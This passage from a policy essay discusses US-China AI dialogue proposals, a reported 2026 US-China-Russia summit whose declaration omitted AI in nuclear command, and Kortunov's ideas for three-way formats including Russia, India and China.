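The incident channel could still be useful. Xiao writes that a false warning or an unintended AI-enabled cyber operation could look like a deliberate attack, with little time to tell the difference, and suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. But most of the topics Xiao proposes for the dialogue are civilian: terrorists and criminals misusing AI, the testing of advanced models, the protection of children and the effects on jobs. These are easier to discuss because neither army has to reveal anything, but two governments could cover all of Xiao's topics without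 discussing targeting software.

Xiao also points to an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced systems but governments have the power to make agreements. This is a better argument for including companies than any Kortunov gave in 2019.

The new contacts could easily break down again. American officials have considered sanctions on Chinese AI companies and security reviews of Chinese models, and a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in an American model. Xiao wants both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet.

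### The three-power summit

For a few days in November 2026, it seemed that Russia might join the United States and China. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The report's unnamed sources said that Ukraine and Korea had largely dropped off the agenda for the coming summit, and that negotiators were focusing on AI in nuclear command because they thought they could agree on it.

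A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch decision suits China better than limits on warheads would, because a state can make it whatever the size of its arsenal. Russia has roughly 5,580 nuclear warheads and the United States about 5,240, together around 90 percent of the world's total, according to the Moscow Times opinion article. China has a much smaller arsenal and is expanding it, so it has good reason to avoid talks that might freeze the difference. Dmitry Stefanovich, the IMEMO researcher, told the Russian state broadcaster RT three days before the summit that neither Russia nor China was currently interested in a three-way format on strategic arms. The American analyst Jennifer Kavanagh also told Kommersant in October that she doubted three-way arms control talks would begin within two years.

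Xi, Vladimir Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Xinhua published in full, has four points. The first three are about reforming the UN, supplying more refined petroleum and restraining the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention AI.

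It is unclear why AI dropped out. Russia may have been an obstacle, since it had earlier opposed such wording and the other two had already accepted it. The newspaper's sources may also have exaggerated how far the talks had got. Russia's working paper would have made a three-way deal awkward as well, because it condemns "formats with limited membership" for working out standards on military AI. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still take up the subject. However, an International Crisis Group analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought that China had avoided committing itself to a three-way nuclear negotiation, which it regards as unfair.

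Kortunov dismissed a three-way format in November 2020. "Let's face it – no US-China-Russia triangle exists now," he wrote in Global Times, in a column whose headline predicted that American "dual containment" of Moscow and Beijing would continue under Biden. The headline suggests that he saw Russia and China on one side and the United States on the other.

On the day of the summit, Kortunov sounded more hopeful. He told Vesti, a Russian state news service, that the conversation had been serious and fairly long, had covered a wide range of questions and had gone beyond what experts expected. The meeting ran for 90 minutes, half an hour over schedule. But expectations were low, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), so they were easy to exceed. CNN judged that the meeting mattered more to the three leaders than any agreement it produced. Kortunov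 did not mention AI in the Vesti interview or say that a triangle now existed. At most, he had gone from denying that the format existed to welcoming its first meeting.

### Russia, India and China

In May 2024, Kortunov suggested that Russia, India and China hold three-way consultations on strategic stability, without the United States. He thought these would contribute to world peace and build trust between Beijing and New Delhi. In December 2020, he had already advised Moscow to stop treating China and India as parallel priorities, because each would be a more valuable partner to Russia if the two worked more with each other.

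Consultations would not bind anyone, so there would be no compliance to check. They could be of some use for military AI, though Kortunov did not propose them for that purpose. China and India are nuclear-armed neighbours, and a missile fired by one would reach the other within minutes. Both therefore have a reason to speed up their warning systems with software, and to worry about errors in the other's. They could tell each other which decisions they reserve for people, and Russia, which is on good terms with both, could host the talks.

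The three could not settle the questions that trouble Russia and China most. Yermakov expects both countries to respond to Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, well before it is ready in the mid-2030s. If they respond by automating more of their nuclear forces, they will have to discuss that with the United States.
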